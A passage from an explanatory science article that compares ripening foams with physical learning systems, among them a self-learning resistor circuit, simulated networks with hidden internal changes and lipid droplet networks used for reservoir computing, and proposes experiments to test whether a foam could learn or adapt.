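where $\mathbf{G}^*$ is the solution, $\mathbf{M}$ is proportional to the curvature of the landscape and $\mathbf{B}$ is the constant push. In a direction where learning corrects deviations at a rate of 50 per second, a push of 2 volts per second moves the resting point by only 0.04 volts. In a flat direction nothing opposes the push, so the setting drifts until it reaches the limit of the hardware.

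This drift resembles a ripening foam more closely than the random jitter of SGD does, because a steady influence drives both the drift and the foam. But over a wide range of cycle lengths, the distance between the circuit's settings at the two ends of a half-cycle grew in proportion to time, as in straight-line motion, while distance in the emulsion grew roughly as time to the power of 0.69. The drift also made the Penn circuit worse at its tasks, since the longer it trained on one, the more it forgot the other. Penn Engineering treats constant motion as a similarity to learning, but the circuit's engineers considered it a fault and wanted to remove it.

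Their remedy, called overclamping, nudges the output by a fixed amount in the right direction, but for less time as the error shrinks. This keeps the learning signal larger than the unwanted push. Dillavou and colleagues tested the method on eight points arranged in a ring, which the circuit had to sort into two classes. They used rings of five sizes and divided the points in each ring into classes in eight ways. The standard method did passably on large rings and much worse on small ones, while overclamping reached a classification error of 0%. The circuit was trained and tested on the same eight points, so the result shows that it can learn but not that it can generalise.

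Nguyen and Vu (2026), in *Blind directions of physical learning networks*, show why internal motion is not a reliable indicator of what such a network has learned. In a simulated network of 16 junctions, eight of them accessible, they changed the resistors in a coordinated way until one conducted 15.2 times as well as before, yet every steady measurement at the accessible junctions stayed the same. They found the same split between visible and invisible changes in recordings from a self-learning circuit. Tracking every bubble in a foam, or every filament in a cell, would therefore not reveal whether it had learned anything, because testing for learning requires someone to choose an output and measure it against a target.

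These networks are still small. Liu describes circuit boards with 100 to 200 adjustable resistors as the next step, though the simulations in *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks* (2025) have up to 2,824. Disordered networks can also learn. *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (2024) trained simulated networks whose layout came from jammed packings, the same kind of arrangement as a wet foam. The rule for changing the connections made them trainable.

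### Droplets that process signals

Engineers at Penn State have made a soft, foam-like material that can process signals. Tkacik (2026) explains in *Tiny droplets can form soft networks for brain-inspired computing* that they place water droplets containing lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, in oil. Where two droplets touch, the lipids form a thin membrane. The membrane stores electric charge, and its channels let ions through at a rate that depends on present and recent voltages. The droplet network's response to a new signal therefore depends partly on earlier ones.

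The team uses these traces for reservoir computing. In this method, a changing input produces a complicated response in a material, and a computer usually learns how to combine measurements of that response into an answer. The material itself doesn't have to change. The engineers measured voltages along a chain of droplets, checked them against a physical model, and then used the model to predict chaotic signals. In these simulations, connected droplets had nearly 50% less prediction error than droplets that responded independently. External equipment still supplies the inputs and measures the responses.

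### What a foam would need

| | Ripening foam | Penn circuit | Penn State droplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | None | Voltages at chosen junctions | Changing electrical signal |
| Target | None | Desired output for each example | Correct prediction of a chaotic signal |
| Readout | None | Voltage at the output | Voltages at individual droplets |
| What changes | Bubble sizes and positions | Resistors, according to the error | Usually the external readout |

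An experimenter could supply the missing parts by pushing on one side of a foam, measuring how far the bubbles move on the other side, and choosing a target for that movement. The push might even have a lasting effect, because squeezing two bubbles together widens their contact, which would speed up gas exchange between them. But the gas would flow from the small bubble to the large one whether or not this brought the foam closer to the target. For the foam to learn, the direction of the change would have to depend on the error.

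Adaptation would be easier to test. Researchers could let two identical foams ripen, one under compression, and compare their stiffness once their bubbles reached the same average size. Any difference would have to last, which is difficult in a material whose bubbles keep disappearing. A foam might also work as a reservoir, since it relaxes slowly and so retains some trace of earlier pushes. The learning would then happen in the external readout, and the foam would have to outperform something simpler, such as a block of rubber.

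The Penn circuit already learns without foam physics, so an adaptive material based on the Penn finding would also have to benefit from what is new in that finding. If drag keeps the material above its energy minima, as it is claimed to do in foams, the material would never get stuck and might be easier to retrain. Engineers could build two versions that differ only in the viscosity of the liquid, train both on one task and then on another, and compare how long each takes to reach the same error.
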